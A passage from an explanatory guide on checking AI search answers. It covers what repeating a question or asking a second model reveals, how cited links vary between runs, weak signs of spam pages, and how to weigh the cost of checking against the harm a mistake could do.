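Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary, but it won't reveal a mistake the model has learned. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example of each from a medical question. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer with the wording of the question. Another kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, so asking it again would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

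Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether an answer is more likely to be right when a model gives it consistently. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right, but the link was weak. For 77% of the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

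These were hard multiple-choice questions for models that are now old, so the 48% is not an error rate for current AI search. Smaller models did better on questions about financial reports. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports how often three of them gave the same wrong answer eight times in a row. On one question set, this happened on 19% of questions for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rate was lowest partly because it rarely gave the same answer all eight times. When all eight answers matched, they were wrong roughly 23% of the time for Qwen and 14% for Llama.

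When a question is repeated, the links in an AI search answer can change too. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski asked three AI search tools the same questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins every day for nine days in February 2026. The table compares pairs of answers to the same question.

| Tool | Typical share of cited websites found in both answers | Pairs with identical sets of websites |
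|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 29% to 31% | 0.1% or less |
| OpenAI's SearchGPT | 33% to 40% | 5% to 8% |
| Perplexity | 50% | 3% to 5% |

The ranges cover the three subjects, and each share is a fraction of all the websites cited in either answer. The sources also kept changing when Sielinski repeated the running-gear questions every ten minutes, an interval too short for much of the web to change.

A new set of links therefore doesn't mean that the facts have changed or that the tool has found independent confirmation, since the new set may include copies of the first. Asking again can still be an easy way to find more pages, and one of them may be the manual. Links may vary less for a rare device than for a consumer product, because there are fewer pages to choose from.

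### Asking a second model

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and reports that errors were about as closely related between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

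Models' wrong answers can overlap more on a specialised subject. Manrique and colleagues found that, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few of the questions were faulty or depended on a document that the models didn't have, which may have added to the overlap.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
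| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 models | 84.3% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who doesn't know which model to trust might gain from asking several. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting, and reports that, on reasoning problems, taking the answer most models agree on can work better than using a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. It also predicts that the method's success depends on the models making different mistakes.

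Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source. In the earlier calculation, the independent source agreed with only 10% of wrong answers, and its agreement raised the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 95%. If a second model agreed with 50% of wrong answers, its agreement would raise that chance to only 81%. The studies mostly tested models without search. Two AI search tools can also share a source, so if both cite the 2021 tutorial, the second tool's answer adds no evidence.

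Disagreement between two tools is more useful than agreement. If one gives `/boot/config.txt` and the other gives `/boot/firmware/config.txt`, the user knows to look up the correct path and doesn't have to trust either answer.

### Signs of a spam page

Readers can sometimes recognise search spam, but none of the usual signs is reliable. The table starts with the strongest.

| Sign | Why it raises suspicion | Why it is weak |
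|---|---|---|
| Stray formatting code or a chatbot's remark to its user | The publisher seems not to have read the page | Most spam has no such traces, and the facts could still be right |
| Thousands of articles by one author whom nobody else mentions | The author may be invented | A company may publish under one name, and many good technicians use nicknames |
| No model numbers, photographs or measurements | The writer may never have seen the product | AI can invent all three, and some official pages are just as vague |
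| The publisher's own product in first place | The page exists to sell something | The technical details of that product may be accurate |
| Many advertisements or affiliate links | The site earns money whether or not it is right | Good product testers use them too, and some spam sites have none |
| Smooth, repetitive wording | Language models often write this way | So do many people, and AI-text detectors make mistakes too |

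Signs that a page is trustworthy can also mislead. Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* describes a pupil who rated an advocacy website highly because it listed contact details, stated its aims and had few advertisements. Andrews points out that anyone can pay for a .org address, and that a site promoting junk science can still reach the top of the search results.

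Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they only help a reader decide where to spend time. If a page full of advertisements gives the same figure as the manual, the figure is probably right. If a plain, well-written page gives a different figure from the manual for the same version, the reader should start with the manual.

### How much checking is enough?

The effort should depend on the damage that a mistake could do. For ordinary mistakes, a user can estimate the time a check would save:

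> Time saved = chance that the answer is wrong × share of mistakes the check would catch × time lost to a mistake

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong and a five-minute check would catch 90% of mistakes. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, the check saves 2.7 minutes on average and isn't worth doing. If it would waste an eight-hour day, the check saves about two hours.

This calculation doesn't help when somebody could get hurt. For mains electricity, gas, brakes, pressure vessels or medical equipment, the user needs the maker's instructions for the exact model, and often a qualified person as well, however confident the answer sounds. Caulfield also recommends more checking for anything with real stakes, but stresses that a user who stops early still benefits from each step already taken.

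One answer can need both approaches. Someone in a hurry could reasonably add the charging line to the Raspberry Pi without looking up the file's address, since the voltage reading will soon show whether it worked. But they should read the paragraph about batteries before connecting one.
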